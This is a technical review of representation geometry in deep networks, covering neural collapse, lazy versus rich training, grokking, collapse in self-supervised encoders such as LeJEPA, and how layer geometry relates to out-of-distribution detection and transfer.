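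The model explains why collapse happens on training images, but it cannot represent new ones. The averaging argument does not depend on what the images show, so it would apply equally to random labels, provided the network could fit them. This is a reason to doubt that collapse on the training set makes a network generalise.

### Too many classes, unequal classes, more layers

The means of K classes need K−1 dimensions to form a simplex. If the layer has fewer, they settle into other widely spaced arrangements, called softmax codes. In a plane, for example, the means of ten classes form a regular decagon, with neighbours only 36 degrees apart.

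The averaging argument still holds when class sizes are unequal, because it treats one class at a time, but the symmetry between classes is lost. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, describe an extreme case known as minority collapse, in which the means of the rare classes merge and the network can no longer tell those classes apart.

Adding depth can make the simplex suboptimal even when the classes are balanced. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) puts several weight matrices after the free activations instead of one. With at least three matrices and four classes, the simplex is only a local optimum, and arrangements using fewer directions have a lower training loss. This is because matrix products are larger when the matrices concentrate their size in fewer directions. If L matrices and the activations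 all have a fixed overall size and spread it evenly over r directions, the size of the logits is proportional to r^(−L/2). For ten classes and four matrices, a simplex needs nine directions, so this factor is 1/81. A decagon needs only two, so the factor is 1/4, about twenty times as large. The decagon's classes are closer together in angle, but its larger logits make predictions more confident and reduce the training loss. As depth goes to infinity, the regular polygon becomes the best arrangement among a broad family analysed in the paper.

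Yet real networks do collapse to simplexes. Garrod and colleagues attribute this partly to width, because a wide network with random initial weights starts out moving towards the simplex. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, may be another reason. Most of the networks in the 2020 experiments had them. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, reports that earlier theoretical work found that approximate collapse is optimal in certain ResNets and transformers with weight decay, and that the approximation improves with depth.

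Networks that predict numbers instead of classes have no class means to collapse to, but their activations collapse in a similar way. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained networks to estimate a person's age from a photograph, or the speed and steering angle of a simulated car. In the last few layers, nearly all the variance in the activations lay in as many directions as there were target numbers. These directions lined up with the weights, and a linear map could recover the targets from the activations. When four targets were repeated measurements of one quantity, the activations collapsed to a single direction.

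### Does collapse make a network generalise?

Papyan and colleagues measured test accuracy when training error first reached zero and again at the end of training. It rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset and fell in three. This fits the idea that collapse helps generalisation, but the loss, the weights and the confidence of the predictions were also changing over the same epochs.

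Garrod and colleagues made a somewhat better comparison, because all their networks had finished training. They attached extra layers of varying depth and width to a ResNet-20 and trained 45 versions on MNIST. Networks whose class means occupied fewer directions tended to do worse on test images, and those that reached neural collapse did best. However, the networks also differed in depth and width, either of which could have affected accuracy in some other way.

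In an interview, AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the discoverers reported that test images also collapse, but much more slowly. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that test images did not collapse for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Complete collapse of the test images onto the right means could not explain perfect generalisation, because it would just be another way of saying that the nearest mean is always the correct one. The claim to test is therefore that collapse on the training images helps a network generalise, but Hui and colleagues found several settings in which more of it went with worse test performance.

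In other experiments, collapse and low error did not always occur together. In Rangamani and Unal's driving task, networks with little weight decay did not collapse but still had low error on both training and test data. On a synthetic task, very strong weight decay produced collapse along with higher error on both. In *The Sign Code* (2026), networks trained on photographs of house numbers still had more spread within classes than between them, although the pattern of positive and negative activations already separated the classes.

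### Suppressing collapse on purpose

Han and colleagues intervened on collapse directly. They measured it with a score that adds up, over all pairs of classes,

$$\text{NCC}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a\neq b}\frac{S_a+S_b}{\|m_a-m_b\|^2}.$$

Here m_a is the mean of class a, and S_a is the total squared distance of its activations from that mean. A low score means tight, well-separated classes. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewarded a high score:

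$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - 0.001 \times \text{NCC}.$$

The angles between the class means stayed close to those of a simplex without the reward, but adding it made the score climb throughout training and the angles drift far from the simplex. Over three runs of 250 epochs, training accuracy and validation accuracy (on images held out from training) were the same with and without the reward. So this network did not need neural collapse to generalise as well as it did.

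The result covers a narrow range of conditions. The ordinary network reached only about 78% validation accuracy because Han and colleagues trained it without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the images). With augmentation and a slightly different architecture, accuracy reached 94%, but the same reward no longer suppressed collapse. A reward ten times stronger made training unstable, and a weaker one had almost no effect. The score can also become very large if just two class means draw close together, even while the other eight classes remain tight. The experiment refutes the claim that generalisation requires the full collapsed arrangement, but it leaves open whether collapse helps in better classifiers. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, used the same suppression method to check their own measure,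 which compares how well a point's own class covers it with how well the whole dataset does, and found that it remained informative without collapse.

In *Flatness is Necessary*, Han and colleagues also tracked collapse while small transformers learned modular arithmetic. These networks can memorise the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. The collapse score began to fall during memorisation, when the network was still failing on new examples. Relative flatness improved sharply only when the network began to generalise.

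### Why collapse and generalisation usually occur together

A network sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely change its loss. Relative flatness corrects for the size of the weights, so that merely rescaling neurons does not alter it. For one image, with activation h and class probabilities p_c, Han and colleagues compute it as

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big),$$

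where W is the last layer's weight matrix and a low κ means a flat minimum. The bracket measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

Their explanation is that collapse makes it easy to reach a flat minimum. In a collapsed network, the correct class outscores every wrong class by the same margin on every training image. Further training can then lower the loss by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s. This multiplies ‖W‖² by s², but the uncertainty shrinks exponentially in s, so κ goes to zero as s grows. Collapse alone doesn't guarantee a flat minimum, because changing s changes κ but not the collapse score. Collapse isn't required either, because scaling up the last layer of any classifier that gets all its training images right also sends κ to zero.

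To test whether flatness matters, Han and colleagues trained networks with a reward for high κ. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, compared with 78% in ordinary training. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reached 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, and κ on CIFAR-10 fell from about 2,210 to 1.9.

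Han and colleagues' evidence for flatness is weaker than their evidence against collapse. Since κ can only be large while the predictions are uncertain, rewarding a large κ encourages the network to stay unsure, which conflicts with learning the labels. They acknowledge this conflict, and had to cap the weights and normalise the activations to keep training stable. The lost accuracy could come from the conflict rather than from sharpness itself. They also note that encouraging flatter minima does not improve generalisation much.

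### A rival account in the space of images

*Neural Expansion* (2026) looks for the cause of generalisation in input space. A training image "covers" a test image if the network's predicted class stays the same along the straight line between them. The paper proposes that a network assigns a new image to a class because many training images of that class cover it, and that training works by extending this coverage.

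In simple networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, 89% to 96% of the lines from training images of the predicted class reached the test image without a change, compared with 32% to 47% before training. For lines from other classes, the figure after training was about 1%. Coverage grows mainly along directions in which changing the image hardly changes the last hidden layer. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input numbers, but typically only 10 to 15 directions have an appreciable effect. This is compatible with neural collapse, since a layer that gives all images of a class nearly the same activation has to ignore most of the differences between them. The paper presents its account as a complement to neural collapse, which describes only the end of training, while the account covers all of it.

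It also includes an intervention. The network saw each training image with a small random change added. In one condition the loss rewarded classifying the changed image correctly, which should expand coverage, and in another it rewarded classifying it wrongly, which should restrict coverage. Coverage here is the share of lines between training images of the same class along which the prediction held:

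| Dataset | Training | Coverage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| MNIST | Expanded | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| MNIST | Restricted | 60.7% | 75.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 73.8% | 85.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Expanded | 74.3% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Restricted | 54.3% | 77.9% |

Accuracy rose and fell with coverage in every case, but the restricted networks had learned to give wrong answers for slightly altered training images. New images also resemble altered training images, so this training should lower accuracy regardless of coverage. On Fashion-MNIST, expansion raised accuracy by about a point, while coverage changed by less than it varied between runs.

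Coverage also explains why a network makes a prediction but not why the prediction is right, since misclassified test images had high coverage too, from training images of the wrong class. Networks trained on random labels still showed coverage of 17% to 24%, compared with more than 80% on standard datasets. Coverage therefore distinguishes these networks better than the collapse score on training images, which can reach zero for random labels as well. But this advantage comes from testing the network on new images, where a difference between learning and memorising would show up anyway.

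## How does training decide whether a representation is rich or collapsed?

Training can fit a classifier to its data by reshaping the hidden layers (rich learning) or while leaving them almost unchanged (lazy learning). The scale of the starting weights largely determines which happens. For image encoders trained without labels, the choice of loss matters more, because the most obvious loss is lowest when every image has the same activation.

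### Two meanings of "rich"

Rich learning often reduces the number of directions a representation uses, although people also call a representation rich when it uses many. An untrained network with random weights can spread its inputs across many directions, which gives it a high effective rank although it has learned nothing. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* compared networks trained on XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. The lazy networks kept the high-dimensional, nearly random arrangement set by their starting weights. The rich ones learned a low-dimensional representation that discarded irrelevant inputs, and only they gave the right answers in a region of input space left out of training. It is clearer to use "rich" only for the learning and "high-dimensional" for a representation that uses many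 directions.

Low dimension and learned features are easy to confuse in experiments too. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict signals of ten numbers generated by systems with three variables. It could predict unfamiliar systems only if it included a trained "bottleneck" layer, whose activations used about three directions. They conclude that generalisation requires a low-dimensional representation. However, the rest of the network, apart from the linear output, had fixed random weights, so without the bottleneck it could not learn features. The best bottleneck also had ten units, as many as the input. The experiment shows that learning features helped, but it doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of low dimension.

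### A network with two weights

The smallest network that can be lazy or rich multiplies its input by one weight and then by another:

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x.$$

The hidden activation is ux. Suppose the product uv has to rise by 1. If both weights start at the same value, gradient descent keeps them equal.

| Both weights start at | Product must go from | Both weights end at | Change in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
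| 0.1 | 0.01 to 1.01 | 1.005 | about tenfold |
| 10 | 100 to 101 | 10.05 | about 0.5% |

Both networks change their output by the same amount, but the small start multiplies the hidden activation by ten and the large start barely moves it. If the weights change by Δu and Δv, the product changes by

$$v\,\Delta u + u\,\Delta v + \Delta u\,\Delta v.$$

With a starting value of 10, the first two terms supply 0.9975 of the required rise. With a starting value of 0.1, they supply only 0.18, and the rest comes from the last term, which is the product of the two changes. When that term is negligible, a network behaves like a linear model, because its output is a weighted sum of quantities fixed at the start and training adjusts only the weights in that sum.

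Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and starts near zero. They made the output start at zero by subtracting the network's initial output, which is why the product above has to rise by 1 instead of reaching 1. In many networks, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger output factor. An extremely wide network can also become lazy under common ways of setting the starting weights.

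To test whether laziness could explain the success of real classifiers, Chizat and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with their outputs multiplied by ten million. A lazy VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the ordinary version, and a lazy ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. The lazy networks failed to fit even their training images, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of them correctly. Fixed features don't necessarily perform this badly, since another linear method with random features had reached 84.2%, but laziness doesn't explain the accuracy of the ordinary networks.

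### Which solution training finds

When a network has more weights than training examples, many settings fit the examples perfectly, and the starting scale affects which one training reaches. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a network that has a separate pair of weights for each input. If βᵢ is the rise in the product uᵢvᵢ, and L is the loss, then gradient descent with tiny steps changes it at the rate

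$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = -\,(u_i^2 + v_i^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i}.$$

When the weights start large, the bracket hardly changes and is the same for every input, so training is ordinary linear regression. When they start small, the bracket grows with the coefficient, so a coefficient that becomes larger than the others also grows faster and can fit the data before the others have changed much.

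For example, suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it. If all the weights start at 10, training ends at about (0.80, 0.40), which uses both inputs. If they start at 0.1, it ends at about (0.96, 0.09), and smaller starting weights bring it closer to (1, 0). Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for this kind of network, very large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while very small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few inputs.

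The sparse solution generalises better when only a few inputs matter. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, whereas the other solution needs about as many examples as there are inputs. This advantage would disappear if every input mattered a little. Small starting weights also slow training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting weights that still allow good generalisation, and they found that standard starting weights in deep networks lie close to the edge of the lazy regime.

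### What geometry adds to weight change

Researchers often judge how rich training was by how far the weights moved, but the weights need to move less if the network starts with good features. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) instead measured the capacity of the activations, which is the number of classes divided by the critical number of neurons from the GLUE framework. Higher capacity means the classes are easier to separate. In small networks trained on synthetic data, capacity distinguished degrees of laziness better than weight change did.

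The amount a network's weights change does not fully describe how its representation changes, as Chou and colleagues found in recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience experiments. Earlier work had classed networks whose starting connections had low rank as richer learners because their weights changed more. Chou and colleagues found that all the networks finished with about the same capacity, but the low-rank ones had started with less. Networks with low-rank starts also ended with groups of activations that had a larger radius but a smaller dimension than those in networks with high-rank starts.

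The geometry also keeps changing after accuracy levels off. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, each class first contracted, then the classes became more aligned with one another, and later they moved apart again. Measuring only how much the weights changed would show that training was still going on, but would not distinguish these stages.

Past a certain point, more feature learning made representations less useful for new classes. Chou and colleagues varied the richness of training on CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes for the 100 new classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose as training became richer but dropped sharply at the richest settings, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images kept improving. The drop coincided with a larger radius for the new classes in VGG-11 and a larger dimension in ResNet-18. These are correlations, because the training setting changed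 both the geometry and the accuracy.

### Grokking as a late change of features

A network can start lazy and become rich later. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that linear classifiers with several layers reach the rich solution even from very large starting weights, if they train long enough. A similar delay may explain grokking, the late rise in accuracy on new examples.

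Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first fits the examples using whatever features it started with, and only later learns features that capture the rule. This requires a lazy start and initial features that suit the task badly. It also requires enough data for the network to learn the rule, but little enough that it can fit the examples without doing so.

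Their simplest case is a two-layer network that has to learn the square of one particular combination of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs about D² examples, while one that learns features needs only about D. With a number of examples in between, test error first rose while the network was fitting a linear function, then fell after one or two thousand epochs, when the weights lined up with the right combination.

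Kumar and colleagues varied laziness by changing the factor that multiplies the network's output. A larger factor lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. The change had the same effect in a network classifying MNIST digits and a one-layer transformer doing modular addition, with the size of the starting weights unchanged. This is good evidence that laziness controls the delay in these small networks. The experiments don't give a formula for the length of the delay, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the role of adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, remains poorly understood.

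Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, which was supposed to shrink the weights until a solution that generalises replaced one that memorises. But Kumar and colleagues found grokking in modular arithmetic without weight decay, and the weights grew during training. Weight decay may still hasten the change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a quick approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one, and notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to poor starting weights, and says that starting with smaller weights or using larger targets can prevent it. Weight size correlates with grokking in many experiments, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers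 its causal role unclear.

### Why matching two views is not enough

Labels stop a classifier from giving all images the same activation, since it could not then tell the classes apart. Encoders trained without labels lack this protection. A common method takes two views of each photograph, such as different crops, and trains the encoder f to give them matching activations by minimising

$$\text{average of } \|f(x) - f(x')\|^2,$$

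where x and x′ are views of the same photograph. If the encoder gives (0, 0) for every image, this loss is exactly zero, and the activations contain no information. Researchers call this complete collapse.

Training that prevents a constant output can still allow dimensional collapse. Suppose an encoder gives every view of a photograph the same activation, and the activations for four photographs are (−3, −3), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 3). The photographs have different activations, but the second number only repeats the first. In a layer with hundreds of numbers, most can be redundant in the same way.

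Contrastive methods push apart the activations of negative pairs, which are views of different photographs, so a constant output has a high loss. However, the activations for a batch of photographs can be well separated while varying along only a few directions, as the four points above do on a line. Jing and colleagues studied this problem, called dimensional collapse, in contrastive learning in 2021. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation in large batches, because doubling the batch size quadruples the number of pairs.

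A method called VICReg instead uses penalties on the covariance. One penalty keeps the variance of each coordinate from shrinking, which rules out a constant output. The four points would satisfy this penalty, but their coordinates are always equal, and a second penalty discourages different coordinates from varying together. Together, the penalties push the variance toward 1 in every direction.

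A representation's coordinates can be uncorrelated and have equal variance, yet its points can still form an odd shape. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives the example of points arranged in an X. Each point is (s, s) or (s, −s) with equal probability, where s follows the standard bell curve. Both coordinates have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, but every point lies on one of two lines. Other methods avoid collapse by training one network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. According to Balestriero and LeCun, removing such safeguards reduces these methods' performance to chance.

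### LeJEPA's case for a Gaussian

LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of method that trains an encoder so that the activation for one view of an input predicts the activation for another. It adds a penalty that pushes the whole distribution of activations towards an isotropic Gaussian, which is bell-shaped with the same spread in every direction.

The argument for this target assumes that nobody knows what the encoder's activations will be used for. Balestriero and LeCun compare representations that carry the same information and have the same total variance, and ask which would serve an unknown task best. For a linear probe fitted by least squares to noisy labels, the uncertainty in the fitted weights is proportional to

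$$\sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k},$$

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the covariance. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5. Equal variances are best, but many shapes besides a Gaussian have them. The Gaussian itself comes from a further proof about probes that average the labels of nearby points. Under smoothness conditions and a fixed overall variance, it gives these probes the smallest average squared bias, to leading order.

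The argument for equal variances concerns the worst possible task, which may not resemble the tasks people care about. Suppose a penalty on large weights makes a probe recover a fraction λ/(λ + 0.1) of the true effect along a direction with variance λ. With equal variances of 1, it recovers 91% in either direction. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95% in the first direction and 50% in the second. The uneven representation is better if the labels depend on the direction with more variance. Das and Chaudhari (2026) raise this objection in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* and point out that natural tasks have structure that an uneven representation can exploit.

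LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg, reduces the problem to one dimension. It projects a batch of N activations zₙ onto random directions a of length 1, and compares each set of projections with the standard bell curve by computing

$$N\int \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{\,i t\, a\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

where w(t) is a weighting function. The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projections, and the term subtracted from it is that of the bell curve. SIGReg averages the result over the random directions. If the projections matched in every direction, the whole cloud would have to be an isotropic Gaussian. A constant output fails because all its projections coincide. The X fails along its diagonals, where half the points project to exactly zero.

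With this penalty, Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 architectures on a ten-class subset of ImageNet without the usual safeguards. Linear probes on all of them reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, a large vision transformer reached 79%. Encoders trained on only 11,000 images of galaxies classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on far larger collections of natural photographs. These results show that LeJEPA prevents complete collapse and learns useful features, but accuracy alone can't show that the activations are Gaussian.

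### Trained encoders miss the target

Das and Chaudhari measured the distribution of LeJEPA's activations and found it was not an isotropic Gaussian. The participation ratio stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout training. One reason is that SIGReg is a weak test in small batches. Das and Chaudhari used gradient descent to find batches of 256 activations that minimised SIGReg while occupying only 48 of 64 dimensions. All of these batches passed the test as Gaussian, as did 90% of similar batches confined to 32 dimensions.

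Projecting onto more directions doesn't help SIGReg detect partial collapse when batches are small. If activations fill r of d dimensions evenly, with an average variance of 1, the variance of their projections varies across directions, with variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For 48 of 64 dimensions, this is 0.010. Even for a true Gaussian, sampling N activations adds about 2/N, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256 and enough to hide the difference. For a batch of 1,024 it is only 0.002, and SIGReg did reject batches of that size that filled 48 dimensions. The guarantee for infinitely many directions therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary training, although SIGReg still penalises severe collapse.

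The other reason is that matching views conflicts with the Gaussian target. In an isotropic Gaussian, an activation's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image i have activations of length ρᵢ, the matching loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i,$$

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of its views disagree. Take a clear photograph with D = 0.1 and an ambiguous one with D = 0.5, and give one of them length 1 and the other length 2. If the ambiguous one is longer, the sum is 2.1, and if the clear one is longer, it is 0.9. Training therefore tends to give ambiguous images shorter activations, and Das and Chaudhari observed this in trained encoders.

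Researchers tested whether removing the dependence between the activations' length and direction helps. On ImageNet-100, an encoder trained with SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. Penalising departures from the Gaussian's lengths and angles separately raised this to 81.0%, but adding a third penalty that made length and direction more independent, as in a true Gaussian, lowered it to 80.0%. This is evidence against the full Gaussian target in this setting, but not against keeping many directions in use. If the lengths and directions each follow the Gaussian's distribution exactly, every eigenvalue of the activations' second-moment matrix (the covariance without subtracting the mean) lies within 2/√d of 1, even when length depends on direction. For 256 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between 0.875 and 1.125.

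PolarReg, the refined version without the independence penalty, reached 77.2% on the full ImageNet after 100 epochs with a large vision transformer, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. With a smaller transformer and 400 epochs, PolarReg reached 76.7%, compared with 79.8% for iBOT, an older method that relies on the safeguards LeJEPA removes.

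## Does the geometry on familiar data predict failure on unfamiliar data?

A classifier trained on cats and dogs may receive a photograph of a zebra. Ideally, it would flag the photograph as unfamiliar (out-of-distribution detection). Its activations should also separate zebras from horses well enough for a linear probe to learn these new classes (transfer). *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found that neural collapse helps detection and harms transfer. Both tasks involve new classes rather than familiar classes under new image conditions.

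### Rejecting new classes and learning them

Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17 classifier on ImageNet-100 and compared its layers on four datasets of new classes. They measured collapse with the NC1 score, which is low when each class forms a tight cluster. Across the layers, NC1 correlated with detection error at 0.77 and with transfer error at −0.60, so the more collapsed layers detected new classes better but transferred worse. But the layers differ in depth too, so these correlations don't show that collapse was responsible.

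Tight clusters help detection because the detector can accept a smaller region around each class mean. Suppose a detector accepts images whose activations lie near a class mean, and it has to accept 95% of familiar images. If a class spreads along a line with a standard deviation of 1.5, the detector must accept everything within about 2.9 of the mean, including an unfamiliar image of a zebra that lies 2 away. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, the limit falls to about 1 and the detector rejects the zebra. This only works if the zebra's activations don't move towards the mean as well.

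The same tightening removes information that a new task may need, such as the settings in the four photographs of cats and dogs. Collapse discards details that vary within the old classes, and new classes often differ in those details.

Harun and colleagues therefore assigned the two jobs to different layers. An encoder supplies the activations for transfer. Two further layers, called the projector, come between the encoder and the classifier's output, and the whole network handles detection. To encourage collapse in the projector, they fixed its weights in a simplex arrangement and rescaled its output to length 1. To discourage collapse in the encoder, they added a penalty proportional to

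$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\|z_n-z_i\|\Big),$$

where the zₙ are the encoder's activations for a batch of N images, rescaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as neighbouring activations merge. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself.

The table gives average errors on eight datasets of new classes. Detection error is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

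| Network | Layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | New encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | New projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | New encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | New projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
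| | New encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | New projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In the two convolutional networks, separating the two jobs improved performance on both, while error on the familiar classes rose by less than one percentage point. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, only detection improved noticeably. Even the best detector failed to flag 65% of unfamiliar images.

Within each new network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, detects better and transfers worse. Comparisons between networks fit the trade-off less well. The new VGG17 encoder is much less collapsed than the ordinary network, yet it also detects better.

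Other experiments on VGG17 suggest that collapse explains only part of the improvement in transfer. Without the penalty, the encoder had an NC1 of 1.31 and a transfer error of 44.6%. With the penalty but with batch normalisation, NC1 was similar, at 1.40, but transfer error was 52.0%. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy gave nearly the same NC1 as the full method (2.27 against 2.18) but a higher transfer error (59.6% against 41.9%). So normalisation and the choice of loss must affect transfer in ways that NC1 doesn't capture.

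### The tunnel effect

The trade-off develops over many layers. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the early layers of a large classifier, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable, while the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the representation and add little accuracy.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 and found that linear probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. Over the later layers, which they call the tunnel, the numerical rank of the activations (the number of covariance eigenvalues at least a thousandth of the largest) fell to about 10, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. When they trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell over these layers along with the rank. In most experiments, the best layer for transfer was the last one before the tunnel.

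Making a simple fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor, which suggests that a task needs a certain number of layers and the rest compress the representation. The tunnel's weights changed little during training, but the finished network still depends on them, since resetting them to their starting values severely reduced accuracy.

These experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks to find out when tunnels form. They measured how much of the best layer's transfer accuracy remained in the last hidden layer. On average across the new datasets, 39 networks kept less than 80%, but four kept at least 95% and so had practically no tunnel.

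Data augmentation raised the average share from 64% to 78%. Using more classes also shortened the tunnel, even when the total number of training images was fixed at 10,000. In one 17-layer VGG, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images. Extra depth made the loss worse. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and both tunnels were weak. The revised hypothesis is that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until no tunnel remains.

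The two papers also disagree about whether the tunnel learns anything specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network on one half of CIFAR-10's classes and then on the other, and found they could swap the two tunnels without losing accuracy. The 2024 study repeated this with a ResNet-18 and the two halves of ImageNet-100. Putting the second tunnel on the first extractor cut accuracy on the first task from 64% to 38%, so CIFAR-10 is probably an unusually easy case.

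Where the effect occurs, it can be used to shrink the network. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) describes a method that finds the start of the tunnel during training and removes the layers after it. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that in pretrained transformers, the best layer for transfer moves earlier as the new data become less like the training data.

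### Comparing networks with similar accuracy

Choosing between trained networks requires a measure that works across networks, ideally one that needs no data from the new task. Chou and colleagues looked for one in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained five families of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached between 88% and 95% on test images. But the networks differed widely in how well they transferred to CIFAR-100 classes, as measured by linear probes.

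They then checked which measurements on CIFAR-10 predicted those differences. They tested measurements including test accuracy, prediction confidence, activation sparsity, NC1, numerical rank, the participation ratio within each class, and the effective dimension, radius and utility from the GLUE framework. Test accuracy and sparsity correlated weakly and inconsistently with transfer. The participation ratio, effective dimension and utility predicted transfer well in all five families, and networks with lower values transferred worse. Numerical rank usually predicted transfer but failed in a few cases, such as VGG-19 trained with stochastic gradient descent, one of the two optimisers. NC1 was less consistent. The results were similar with ImageNet classes in place of CIFAR-100 and with measurements taken on the training images.

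Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with low dimension and low utility relies on too few features. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow is on a beach. This explanation fits the correlations, but the experiments didn't identify which features the networks used. The pattern holds only among trained networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have very high dimension and still transfer badly.

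This pattern did not extend to familiar classes under new image conditions. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, fog, brightness changes and other corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. A network can discard many differences between cats and still recognise a cat in fog, so there is less reason to expect low dimension to hurt accuracy.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

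For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with two sets of trained weights. The second set, v2, always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. If one set's effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, pets and skin lesions.

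The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The text describes predictions for 15 architectures, 14 favouring v1 and one favouring v2. But 126 is 14 times 9, and the published results list 14 architectures, 13 of them with predictions for v1. Three show how the results varied:

| Architecture | Weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Pets | Correct predictions |
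|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y 800MF | v1 | 11.3 | 76.4% | 52.9% | 91.8% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 9.4 | 78.8% | 43.4% | 92.4% | |
| ViT-H/14 | v1 | 9.9 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 96.3% | 1 of 9 |
| | v2 | 8.3 | 88.6% | 88.9% | 96.7% | |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | v1 | 9.2 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 92.0% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 10.6 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 93.2% | |

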